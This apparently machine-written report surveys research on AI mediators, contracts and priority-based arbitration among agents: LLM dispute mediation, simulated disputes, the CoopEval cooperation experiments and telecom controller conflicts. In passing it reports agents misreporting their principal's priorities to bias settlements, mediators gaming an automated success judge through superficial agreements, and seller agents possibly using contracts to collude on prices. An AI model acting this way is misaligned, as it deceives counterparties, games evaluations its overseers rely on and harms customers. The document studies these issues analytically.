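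The mediator searches past cases for ideas and suggests an almond cake that needs only the zest, with a liqueur that needs no juice. The second sister refuses because the almond cake has no interesting history. She had chosen her own cake partly because its history would make good conversation, but had not told the mediator this. Her refusal supplies the missing information, and the mediator then finds a Santiago tart, which needs only zest and has an interesting history. Both sisters accept. If the mediator can only repeat its last proposal, the process ends without a settlement.

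### What a mediator adds to bargaining

Both examples depend on an option the parties did not know about. A mediator can help in other ways even when the parties know all the options.

An agent can confidentially tell a mediator about priorities that it would hide from its opponent. But the mediator's proposal can reveal information. For example, if the proposal is that the mirror agent should ask for a screw, the mirror agent learns that the picture agent has one.

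Information could also leak through the mediator's records. Trescak and colleagues' mediator keeps only general rules, such as how to hang a mirror, and discards the facts about particular agents. Sierra and colleagues' mediator stores the participants, their goals and their arguments along with the solution. Sierra and colleagues also describe mediation as confidential. Yet they suggest that if it fails, an arbitrator could receive the parties' positions and the proposals made during mediation, and an agent that expects this will tell the mediator less.

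A mediator can also spare both agents from making the first offer. A seller's agent that opens at $75 can hardly ask for $80 later, and a buyer's agent that quickly raises its offer reveals that it is eager to buy. If a mediator suggests $65 and privately asks each agent whether it accepts, neither has conceded anything unless both agree. The procedure of Trescak and colleagues loses part of this benefit. Direct negotiation begins only when exactly one agent has rejected a proposal, so the agent that rejected it can infer that the other accepted it and can hold out for more.

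None of this works unless the agents trust the mediator. In another version of their paper, Trescak and colleagues say the mediator is guaranteed to be neutral, but they do not explain how. The agents' right to refuse a proposal gives them only limited protection. In the dispute over Monday's hour, a mediator that favours the hospital could propose that the hospital take the hour and give up one later hour, which gives the hospital 8 points and the institute 3. A mediator that favours the institute could propose that the hospital give up four later hours, which gives the hospital 2 points and the institute 12. Each agent would do better to accept either proposal than to end with nothing, so a biased mediator could favour one side without provoking a refusal.

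### Empty bargaining ranges and false reports

If a camera is worth $60 to its seller and $45 to the only buyer, no price suits both, and a mediator cannot change that with better wording. It has to introduce something new, such as another buyer or a cheaper camera. The screwdriver was the new element in the dispute over the nail. When the mediator has nothing to add, it helps most by telling the agents to stop negotiating.

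A mediator can also miss a bargaining range. If it took the exaggerated prices in the previous section's camera example as the agents' real limits, it would find no price acceptable to both. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, also described there, shows that this problem has no general solution.

False reports can also distort a settlement that both agents accept. Suppose the mediator in the dispute over Monday's hour tries to give the worse-off agent as many points as possible. With honest figures, it proposes that the hospital give up two later hours, and each agent gets 6 points. But suppose the hospital's agent claims that Monday's hour is worth 6 points when it is worth 10. Giving up two later hours would then appear to leave the hospital with only 2 points, so the mediator proposes one hour instead. This appears to give the hospital 4 points and the institute 3, but the hospital actually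 gets 8. The institute accepts its 3 points because the alternative is 0, and nothing in the outcome reveals the lie. Confidentiality makes lying easier, since the institute's agent never sees the figure and cannot challenge it.

### A language model between a buyer and a seller

The early mediation programs needed people to write their knowledge as formulas or store it as past cases. A language model can instead read a dispute in ordinary language and suggest terms. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared a language model mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator.

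The dispute was over a basketball jersey that a buyer had ordered for a sick nephew. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong one, while the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

The sellers were 164 people recruited online in the United States, and the buyer was always GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hale and Gratch used a model as the buyer because earlier disputes of this kind had usually broken down when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger, and many human buyers did not get angry. Before the chat, each seller divided 100 points among the issues, and sellers earned a larger bonus the more points they won in the settlement. The mediators could see both sides' points.

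In 55 disputes, a small version of GPT-5 decided after each message whether to step in, and the full model wrote the mediator's messages. In 50 others, the mediator was another online participant without professional training. The remaining 59 had no mediator.

The clearest difference was in emotion. GPT-4.1 rated how much anger, fear and sadness the seller's messages expressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined score fell from an average of 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It did not change significantly around the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated chats where the AI would have stepped in. These ratings are a rough measure, however. In a sample that Hale and Gratch checked, they correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The result is therefore better evidence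 that the sellers' wording became less angry than that their feelings changed.

The evidence on joint gains is weaker. Sellers and buyers could gain by trading one issue for another. A refund was worth 57 points to the buyer, while avoiding one was worth about 39 to the average seller. Removing the buyer's bad review was worth about 30 to the seller, while keeping it up was worth 14 to the buyer, so exchanging a refund for the review's removal would raise their combined points. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the better disputants did with the AI mediator than with a human one. For combined points, this pattern fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). The comparison left out disputes without a mediator, so it does not show that an AI mediator increased joint gains.

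The AI mediator did not clearly help people to settle either. Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It typically proposed complete packages, such as a return for a full refund with neutral updates to both reviews. One human mediator said only that both sides would have to make some compromises. Hale and Gratch think the trade-offs may explain the pattern in joint gains, but they did not test this. The human mediators were novices, and trained ones would presumably have suggested more trade-offs.

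### Mediation with simulated disputants

Because human participants are expensive and real mediations are usually confidential, *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to play everyone involved. Its system, AgentMediation, takes 330 civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court. The parties state their claims, and the mediator receives the established facts and proposes a solution. They discuss it for up to five rounds before the mediator makes a final proposal. Chen and colleagues ran more than 14,000 of these mediations.

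They also instructed one or all of the parties to behave in a particular way. The table shows how often all parties accepted the final proposal, first with the language model DeepSeek-V3 and then with GLM-4-Plus.

| Instruction | DeepSeek, one party | DeepSeek, all parties | GLM, one party | GLM, all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 71% | 71% |
| Compromise | 95% | 99% | 80% | 87% |
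| Collaborate | 93% | 99% | 78% | 82% |
| Accommodate others | 88% | 97% | 79% | 75% |
| Avoid conflict | 54% | 37% | 69% | 45% |
| Compete | 29% | 11% | 42% | 18% |

Competitive agents refuse far more settlements. One competitive party was enough to cut DeepSeek's success rate from 82% to 29%. The cause of the dispute also mattered. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the cases to emphasise competition over resources, the success rate was 47%. In a smaller test on 100 cases, combining that change with competitive instructions for everyone reduced the rate to 1%, while collaborative instructions brought it to 90%.

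High acceptance rates did not always mean high satisfaction. When all the DeepSeek parties were instructed to be accommodating, they accepted 97% of proposals but rated their satisfaction at only 53 out of 100, slightly below the 55 they gave without special instructions. The DeepSeek mediator also missed most of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for the cases. It cited 30% of them without access to a legal database and 36% when given ten provisions retrieved from one.

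To check realism, legal experts wrote their own versions of 20 mediations, and expert comparisons found the simulations about as good on most points. This suggests that the simulated dialogues resemble what lawyers expect of a mediation, but it does not show that real disputants would have accepted the same proposals.

In *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of simulation into a benchmark for mediators. They took 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation and had language models reconstruct them as dialogues, constrained by the recorded facts and laws. Each case has three or four parties on average. Wei and colleagues labelled the mediator's messages with 11 strategies, such as asking one party to consider the other's position. In the tests, language models play the parties, and the mediator has up to 20 turns to settle the dispute.

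ProMediAgent, a mediator that Wei and colleagues trained on these cases, succeeded in 91% of the test disputes, compared with 68% when it chose its strategies at random. Two models made for legal work succeeded in 54% and 62% with ordinary instructions, while an old general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, succeeded in 85%. All the models tested are small or old, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging what current models can do.

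A language model also decides whether each dispute has ended successfully, which creates a loophole. Wei and colleagues found that some mediators obtained a superficial agreement without dealing with all the parties' claims, which they call "short-cut resolution". To detect it, they track each party through four stages of readiness to settle and average the change from start to finish. ProMediAgent had the best success rate but scored 0.99 on this measure, below the 1.09 of a general model that settled only 77% of disputes. Experienced human mediators also judged a sample of the dialogues, and their judgments correlated fairly strongly with the measure (0.74).

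### How much carries over to AI agents

The finding on emotion may matter least for AI agents. An agent that books computing time doesn't get angry, although a language model can write as if it were angry, as GPT-4o did when playing the buyer. Trade-offs are more likely to carry over, because they require only that the parties have different priorities. But Hale and Gratch gave the mediator both sides' priorities, and the sellers' bonuses gave them a reason to state these honestly. An agent bargaining for a principal may gain by misreporting the principal's priorities, as the hospital's agent did above.

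The simulated disputants are AI agents, so their behavior shows that language models' instructions can largely determine whether they accept a mediator's proposal. But they were playing people and had no principals whose money or machine time depended on the result. They lost nothing by accepting a bad settlement, and nobody had to carry it out. In AgentMediation, the same model also played the mediator and all the parties, whereas agents from different companies may be harder to reconcile.

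In a more direct test, the agents would have private payoffs and could lie about them. Researchers could use the rental contract from the MIT competition, add a mediator to half of the negotiations and compare the points each side earned with and without it. The power-grid experiment described later is closer to such a test than the studies in this section, because its mediator works with programs that have conflicting plans for the same equipment.

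## Mediation by delegation and binding contracts: the CoopEval experiments

A mediator that only gives advice can point out a deal that two agents have overlooked. It helps less when the agents already know what would suit them both but are in a social dilemma, where each does better for itself by not cooperating even though all are better off if all cooperate. In the CoopEval experiments, Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of changing such a dilemma so that self-interested agents have a reason to cooperate. The two that worked best were delegation to a mediator that acts for the agents and contracts under which agents pay each other depending on what they do.

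### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the agents of two companies can each store a backup of the other company's files. Each agent starts with 1 point. An agent that stores a backup loses 1 point, and the other agent gains 2. Storing the backup counts as cooperating, and not storing it as defecting. The table shows the first agent's points, then the second's.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
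|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Two self-interested agents therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 2 if both had cooperated.

A mediator that only recommends actions does not help, because defecting still gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the mediator recommends. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues left out these mediators, as well as conversations in which agents make unenforced promises.

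### What an acting mediator changes

Now suppose a mediator offers to act for the agents and publishes its plan. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that agent. The next table shows what an agent gets from each of its three options.

| Agent's choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects | Other agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
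| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If only one agent delegates, the mediator defects for it. That agent gets 3 points if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, the same as if it had defected itself. If both agents delegate, each gets 2 points. If one of them defected instead, it would get only 1, because the mediator would then defect for the other. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing for oneself, and it is better whenever the other agent delegates.

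Delegation by both agents is stable only if the mediator does not cooperate on behalf of a lone delegator. If it did, the other agent could exploit the delegator by staying out and defecting, which would earn it 3 points.

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz set out the general theory in 2009. In their definition, agents may send the mediator messages, and its plan can depend on them. In a mediated equilibrium, no agent gains by being the only one to stay out. As *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recounts, they also proved that a mediator can achieve any such equilibrium without messages, knowing only which agents have delegated. If all the agents are in identical positions, at least one mediated equilibrium also gives the group the highest possible total payoff.

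Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly studied a stricter test, under which no group of agents should gain by leaving together. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz applied that kind of test to mediators that choose routes on agents' behalf. They compared mediators with different amounts of information and found a class that could achieve fair and efficient outcomes that no group would want to abandon.

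### What a contract changes

Under a contract, the agents keep control of their own actions but agree in advance on payments. Suppose any agent that defects must pay 2 points to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now gives an agent 2 points and defecting gives it 1, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice, because an agent gains 1 point by defecting when there is no payment. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used a payment of 1.5 points in the same game, with 3 points subtracted from every payoff.

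Selfish agents have a reason to sign because they get 2 points each if both sign, whereas if either refuses, they play the original game and get 1 each. The joint signature matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues note, the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that agents who can only commit to payments individually will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### What the theory guarantees

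An equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect. Theorem 1 in CoopEval applies to games in which the agents choose simultaneously. If every agent prefers some other outcome to an equilibrium of such a game, the agents can get that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium, provided that they have an acting mediator or can sign contracts.

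The theorem also covers repetition, where the same agents play the game over many rounds, and reputation, where agents change partners but can see their partners' records. Neither needs a mediator or contract, but both require another round to be likely enough. The theorem's equilibria are also subgame perfect. Following the plan remains each agent's best choice at every stage, so no agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out.

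In each case, the proof uses the same kind of threat, that if any agent departs from the better outcome, everyone returns to the worse one. A mediator plays the better outcome if all the agents delegate, and otherwise plays the old equilibrium for the agents that delegated, so an agent that stays out gets no more than it did before. A contract pays each agent more for doing its part than it could gain by doing anything else.

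With repetition, agents cooperate until someone defects and then defect in every later round. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in each later round. Tewolde and colleagues told the agents that there was always an 80% chance of another round, so the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, or 4 points in total. The agents could see only the last three rounds, but the expected loss over three rounds is about 1.95 points, which is still more than the 1 point gained.

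However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four changes. An agent that expects the other to defect gets 1 point whether it delegates or defects, so it has no reason to delegate. Likewise, signing a contract achieves nothing if the other agent won't sign. The theorem therefore shows only that rational agents can cooperate.

An outside party with money could remove this uncertainty. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) summarises another result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, about a third party that can promise payments but cannot communicate with the agents. For any equilibrium in which agents don't randomise, it can promise payments that make each agent's equilibrium action its best choice whatever the others do, and it pays only if someone departs from the equilibrium. In the backup example, it could promise a tenth of a point to any agent that delegates alone. Delegating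 would then score higher than defecting in every column of the table, so both agents would delegate and the third party would pay nothing, though the agents would still have to believe that it could pay.

### How the experiments worked

Tewolde and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games:

- **Public goods.** Three agents have 1 point each and can put it in a common pot. The pot grows by half and is shared equally. Everyone ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if none do, but each contributor gets back only half of what it put in.
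- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2.
- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, while the business decides whether to share its returns. Both get 10 points if the investor invests and the business shares, and 4 if neither does. If the investor invests and the business keeps everything, the business gets 20 and the investor nothing.

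Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which they counted as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points. They gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1 so that the models could not recall a familiar game by name. Every combination of models played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. Newer models have appeared since, so the results are more useful for comparing ways of changing the game than for ranking today's models.

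The agents had to design the mediator or contract themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it found acceptable. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Under mediation, each agent then chose whether to delegate to the mediator or act for itself. Under a contract, each agent chose whether to sign, and the payments applied only if all of them signed.

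### Contracts and mediation did best

The table shows the agents' average points on a scale where 0 is the score when every agent defects and 1 is the score when every agent cooperates. The columns for single games show the published payoffs converted to the same scale.

| Change to the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
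| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without any change to the game, the models almost always defected, except GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most games. Models that answered without reasoning also defected, so reasoning was not the cause.

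Contracts beat mediation on average, but nearly all of their lead comes from the public goods game. In the other games the two were within 0.05 of each other, and in the trust game repetition beat both. The public goods game is the only one with three players, which probably explains why mediation did poorly there. If the mediator contributes when only two agents delegate, those two earn 1 point each, no more than they would get by defecting, while the agent that stays out gets 2. The mediator therefore has to defect unless all three delegate, so a single agent that doesn't delegate ends cooperation for everyone. Once all three have signed a contract, an agent that defects is penalized, and the others still have a reason to contribute.

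The theory gives no reason to expect reputation to do so badly. Agents often defected in the first round, before anyone had a record. They then cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Longer records, which gave agents more information, also led to a lower score. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation even worked better when another round was less likely, although agents then have less reason to protect their records.

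In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a later article about the project, Tewolde suggests that some changes are easier for a model to understand than others. A contract states the new payoffs, and mediation reduces the final decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to interpret a history and guess how its partner will behave. The agents also had no way to agree on what counted as a good record, such as whether defecting against a known defector was acceptable. Tewolde therefore cautions that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the mechanisms. A reputation system with clear shared rules might do much better.

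In an additional game, the stag hunt, two agents do best if both hunt a stag, and neither gains by deserting the other, so they only have to trust each other enough to try. Contracts were the only change that did not solve this trust problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because working out the payments complicated a simple game.

### The quality of the agents' proposals

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, so a bad result could come from a bad proposal or from not using a good one. Tewolde and colleagues checked for both.

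For each proposed mediator, the CoopEval experiments tested whether cooperation would result if every agent delegated to it, and whether any agent would then gain by leaving. Between 80% and 89% of the proposals passed in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The rates were about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, as did Qwen's in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

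Contracts had to pass a stricter test, which required cooperating to be at least as good as defecting whatever the other players did. In the public goods game, 94% of contracts passed, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, perhaps because its two players have different roles while a contract sets the same payments for both. Claude's contracts passed 83% of the time in that game, and the other models' contracts passed between 50% and 67% of the time.

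The agents needed only one good proposal, because they could pick it out by voting. At least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, except for mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. All the agents then signed the winning contract at even higher rates.

Delegation was less reliable. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote, which lowered their partners' scores as well as their own. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegation as its best option, but the model then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". On the 0 to 1 scale, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85.

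Contracts can also spread the gains unevenly, because payments move points from one agent to another. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point that universal defection would have given it. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from universal cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this part of the experiment. The scores varied widely between repetitions, but they show that some agents can do badly under contracts even when the overall average is high.

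### What happened under simulated selection

People may switch to agents that earn them more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let each model's share grow or shrink according to how well it did against the current mix. They repeated this step 1,000 times and then measured the average points in the final population.

Without any change to the game, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition it rose to 0.99, and with mediation and contracts to 1.00. (Tewolde and colleagues could not run the same calculation for reputation.)

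The average rose in this simulation because models that defected or failed to delegate earned less and became rare, which left the others with more reliable partners. The models themselves did not learn. Under these rules, an agent that pursued its own interest well also tended to cooperate. This is encouraging for a platform whose users choose their own agents, because it doesn't depend on goodwill. The later section on protecting the worst-off discusses whether designers should rely on incentives like these or on ethical standards.

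This kind of selection also requires people to notice which agents do well. Participants in Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker model bargained for them. If users of a real platform were equally unaware, poor agents could stay in use for a long time, and the averages before selection would be the better guide.

### Earlier experiments with learning agents

Researchers tested mediation with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, before anyone tested it on language models. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the mediator was also a learning program. Its reward was the total earned by the agents that delegated to it, and it was given no plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned the plan described above, cooperating about 98% of the time when both agents delegated and about 1% of the time when only one did. The agents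 learned to delegate in about 96% of cases.

A mediator that maximised its members' total payoff failed in larger groups. Suppose three agents can each put 1 point into a pot that doubles and is then shared equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1 point. If only two contribute through the mediator, they gain ⅓ of a point each, while the agent that stayed out gains 1⅓ points, more than the 1 point it would gain by joining them.

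The researchers solved this by adding two conditions to the mediator's training: an agent should not lose by joining or gain by staying out. With two members, such a mediator should contribute for them only 75% of the time. The outsider then gains 1 point on average, the same as if it had joined, but the two members gain only a quarter of a point each until it does.

On a scale from 0 to 1, three learning agents scored 0.01 with no mediator, 0.65 with the simple mediator and 0.89 with the improved one. For ten agents, the scores were 0, 0.01 and 0.83. In a multi-round version of the game, three agents scored 0.48 when they could leave the improved mediator after every round, and 0.99 when they had to commit for ten rounds at a time. With the longer commitment, the mediator only has to make delegation worthwhile on average over the ten rounds.

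Christoffersen and colleagues studied contracts in the same way. In one of their simulations, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning itself earns nothing. One agent can offer to pay another for each square of river the other cleans. With contracts and a suitable training method, selfish agents did about as well in such simulations as a single program controlling all of them.

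Christoffersen and colleagues also proved a stronger result than Theorem 1. If one agent may propose any contract up to a certain size, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total, so universal defection is no longer stable. But the proposer can take the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could ask the other agent for a signing fee of 1 point, which would leave the other with 1 point, the same as without a contract, and the proposer with 3. CoopEval's vote gives the other agents a chance to choose a fairer proposal but doesn't guarantee one.

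### Known payoffs

Every agent in CoopEval knew exactly what each outcome was worth to everyone. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) points out that most experiments in which language models share a resource also state the rewards explicitly. People often cooperate with much less information, by relying on rules of thumb, talking to each other and punishing those who take too much.

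An acting mediator depends less on exact figures than a contract does. Suppose a contract sets the payment for defecting at 1.5 points, but storing the backup costs one agent 1.8 points instead of the expected 1. That agent would rather pay than store it. Under the mediator's plan, the same agent gets 1.2 points if both delegate and 1 point if it stays out, so it still delegates. The plan works as long as each agent prefers cooperation by both to defection by both, whereas the contract's payment must also exceed the cost of cooperating. The agents could set a very high payment to be safe, but it would be harder to collect and do more damage if someone were wrongly accused of defecting.

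### A mediator that keeps to its plan

In the experiments, software carried out the winning plan exactly. A real mediator might malfunction, or its owner might favour one side. Such a mediator could accept delegation from both agents and then cooperate for one while defecting for the other, leaving the first with 0 points and the second with 3.

An agent can tolerate some risk of this. Suppose it knows that the other agent will delegate. If it stays out and defects, it gets 1 point. If it delegates, it gets 2 points from an honest mediator and 0 from one that betrays it. Delegating is therefore better on average if the chance of betrayal is below one half. With less to gain from cooperation, the agent would need more confidence in the mediator. The two companies could inspect the mediator's code and run it on a machine that neither controls alone.

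The mediator also needs more power than a contract's administrator. It would need access to both companies' storage to store the backups itself. The administrator would only have to check afterwards whether each backup existed, and then move the money.

### Payments that someone can enforce

CoopEval added the contract's payments to the agents' scores automatically. Christoffersen and colleagues made the same choice and state that contracts cannot be broken in their model. In a contract between companies, an agent could defect and then refuse to pay. If the payment is 2 points and the other agent has a 40% chance of collecting it, the expected penalty is only 0.8 points, and defecting is profitable again. The contract deters defection only if that chance exceeds one half. A deposit held by a third party would solve this, but it would tie up each agent's money. The section on arbitrating agents'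 contracts covers other ways to recover a payment.

Someone also has to establish who defected. This is easy when an agent promised to produce a file, but harder when it promised to work carefully. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract need not record every action if the results alone reveal who broke the agreement. When several agents could have caused the same bad result, the result doesn't show which one to penalise.

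### Cooperation at someone else's expense

CoopEval's scores count only the players' points. In the traveller's dilemma, cooperation means that two sellers both charge $5 instead of competing the price down to $2. Their customers would call that price-fixing, and a contract that fines the cheaper seller would make it more stable. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support such collusion, and Tewolde lists the problem as an open question for the project. A marketplace that lets sellers' agents sign contracts with each other would therefore need to check what those contracts reward, since the agents have no reason to object.

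## Arbitration by priority: automated controllers in telecom networks

Negotiation, mediation and contracts all need the agents' consent at some point. A company that owns all the agents can instead install a program that decides which one takes priority, without needing their consent. This approach suits mobile networks because many automated controllers adjust the same equipment. One may be designed to extend coverage, another to save energy, a third to raise throughput (the rate at which data reaches users) and a fourth to hold down costs.

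Each controller works in a closed loop: it observes the network, analyses the data, decides what to change, makes the change and starts again. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) describes how such controllers come into conflict and how those conflicts can be handled. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is a work in progress, not a standard, and expires on 12 December 2026. It reports no experiments. Much of it builds on documents from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Janz and colleagues contribute to ETSI's work, which may influence their view that no other standards body has covered the subject as fully as ETSI.

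In this account, agents come into conflict through their actions. A program that only monitors the network and writes reports cannot directly conflict with anything. If two programs represent the network differently, the difference matters only when it leads to incompatible actions.

### Two limits that no plan can meet

An operator can give a controller an intent, which specifies a result and leaves the method to the controller. Suppose one controller's intent is to keep users' throughput in a cell (the area one radio station covers) below 5 megabits per second (Mbps), perhaps to save capacity for other services, while another controller's intent is to keep throughput in the same cell above 8 Mbps. These figures come from ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Intent-driven autonomous networks; Generic aspects* (2024). Throughput can't be both below 5 and above 8 Mbps,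 so extra equipment or better scheduling would not help. Janz and colleagues call this a hard contradiction.

A coordinator can detect the conflict by comparing the two intents before either controller acts. It can then refuse one request, return it to whoever made it, or apply a priority rule. If the demand for 8 Mbps has priority, the coordinator lifts the cap.

ETSI's report also suggests averaging competing requirements to avoid favouring any one intent. Here the average is 6.5 Mbps, which breaks both limits. A compromise helps only if someone would accept less than they asked for, and the coordinator cannot tell that from the limits alone. If it returns the request, the owner can say whether they would accept less.

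### Two sound actions with a bad result

In another of ETSI's examples, a coverage controller changes an antenna's angle while an energy controller switches on a power-saving feature. The network can carry out both instructions, but the power saving weakens the coverage that the new angle was supposed to improve. ETSI calls this an impact-level conflict. Comparing the two instructions does not reveal it, because they concern different settings. A conflict would be easier to spot if one controller tried to switch the power-saving feature off to raise throughput while the other tried to switch it on.

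The coordinator can apply a priority rule only once it detects a conflict. It can test both actions first on a digital twin, a software model of the network, or let them go ahead and measure coverage afterwards. The twin may be too slow for a controller that has to act immediately, and Janz and colleagues caution that its accuracy has to be established case by case.

They also describe a clash caused by timing. An operator raises the capacity of a network slice, a part of the network set aside for a particular service. One controller directs the change, and three others respond to it:

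- The radio controller takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second.
- The controller for the links behind the antennas needs seconds or minutes to change its routes and queues.
- The admission controller is already letting in users up to the new, higher limit.

Until the slow controller catches up, data on the neighbouring slice arrives too late and users at its edge get too little throughput. Each controller did its job correctly, and no single request would have raised an alarm.

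Janz and colleagues think the choice of remedy should usually depend more on whether a conflict is visible in advance or only in operation than on what type of conflict it is. They also believe that most conflicts in live networks are visible only in operation, though they give no count.

### Five types of conflict and their remedies

The draft sorts conflicts into five types. The table splits soft contradictions in two because disputes over goals and disputes over resources need different remedies.

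| Type | Example | Remedies the draft considers suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | Throughput below 5 Mbps and above 8 Mbps | Arbitration, refusal and renegotiation, precedence |
| Soft contradiction between goals | A minimum bandwidth and a maximum cost | Weighing the goals, negotiation, argumentation |
| Soft contradiction over a resource | Several services competing for one link | Markets, dividing the resource, priority queues, constraint optimisation |
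| Action and ordering conflict | Two changes to one station, where the result depends on which comes first | Detection before execution, sequencing, priority, constraint optimisation |
| Impact-level conflict | A better antenna angle undone by power saving | Digital twin, joint analysis and decision, checks afterwards |
| Intent against something that is not an intent | A new goal that contradicts a setting an engineer entered by hand | Norms, argumentation, restating the setting as an intent, precedence |

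In a soft contradiction, the demands compete, but it may be possible to meet both. For example, more bandwidth usually costs more, but nobody may know in advance whether the minimum bandwidth required fits the budget. In the last type, there is no other agent to bargain with, but restating the engineer's setting as an intent allows it to be weighed against the new goal.

In constraint optimisation, a program assigns a penalty to each unwanted combination of settings and looks for the settings with the lowest total penalty. In argumentation, agents give reasons for and against each option, and a formal model determines which reasons defeat which. Janz and colleagues recommend argumentation when someone will have to explain and defend the decision.

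Weighing goals means scoring each possible outcome on every goal and choosing the one with the highest weighted total. For example, a coverage controller and an energy controller might each score three transmit power levels for the same cell.

| Transmit power | Coverage score | Energy score | Total, equal weights | Total, coverage counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Medium | 7 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
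| High | 9 | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Strict priority for coverage selects high power, although moving up from medium gains only 2 points for coverage and loses 5 for energy. Equal weights select medium power, while tripling the weight on coverage selects high power again. Weighting the goals accounts for how much each controller gains or loses, which strict priority ignores, but someone has to choose the weights and put coverage and energy on one scale.

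### How a coordinator handles a clash

ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation* (2021) describes what a coordinator can do before, during and after a clash. Suppose the coverage controller plans to set a cell to high power at two o'clock and the energy controller plans to set it to low power at the same time.

1. When the operator installs a controller, the coordinator identifies which other controllers it may affect. Someone, typically a human operator, then adjusts their goals to fit together.
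2. Before acting, each controller submits a plan that states what it will change and when. The coordinator compares the plans, finds that two of them change the same cell at two o'clock, and notifies the controllers.
3. The coordinator chooses the best combination of plans under the operator's selection policy. It can take into account how similar actions turned out in the past.
4. If necessary, an authorised party disables an action, such as the energy controller's ability to lower the power. It can also permit the action only under a stated condition, for example when network usage is above 80%.
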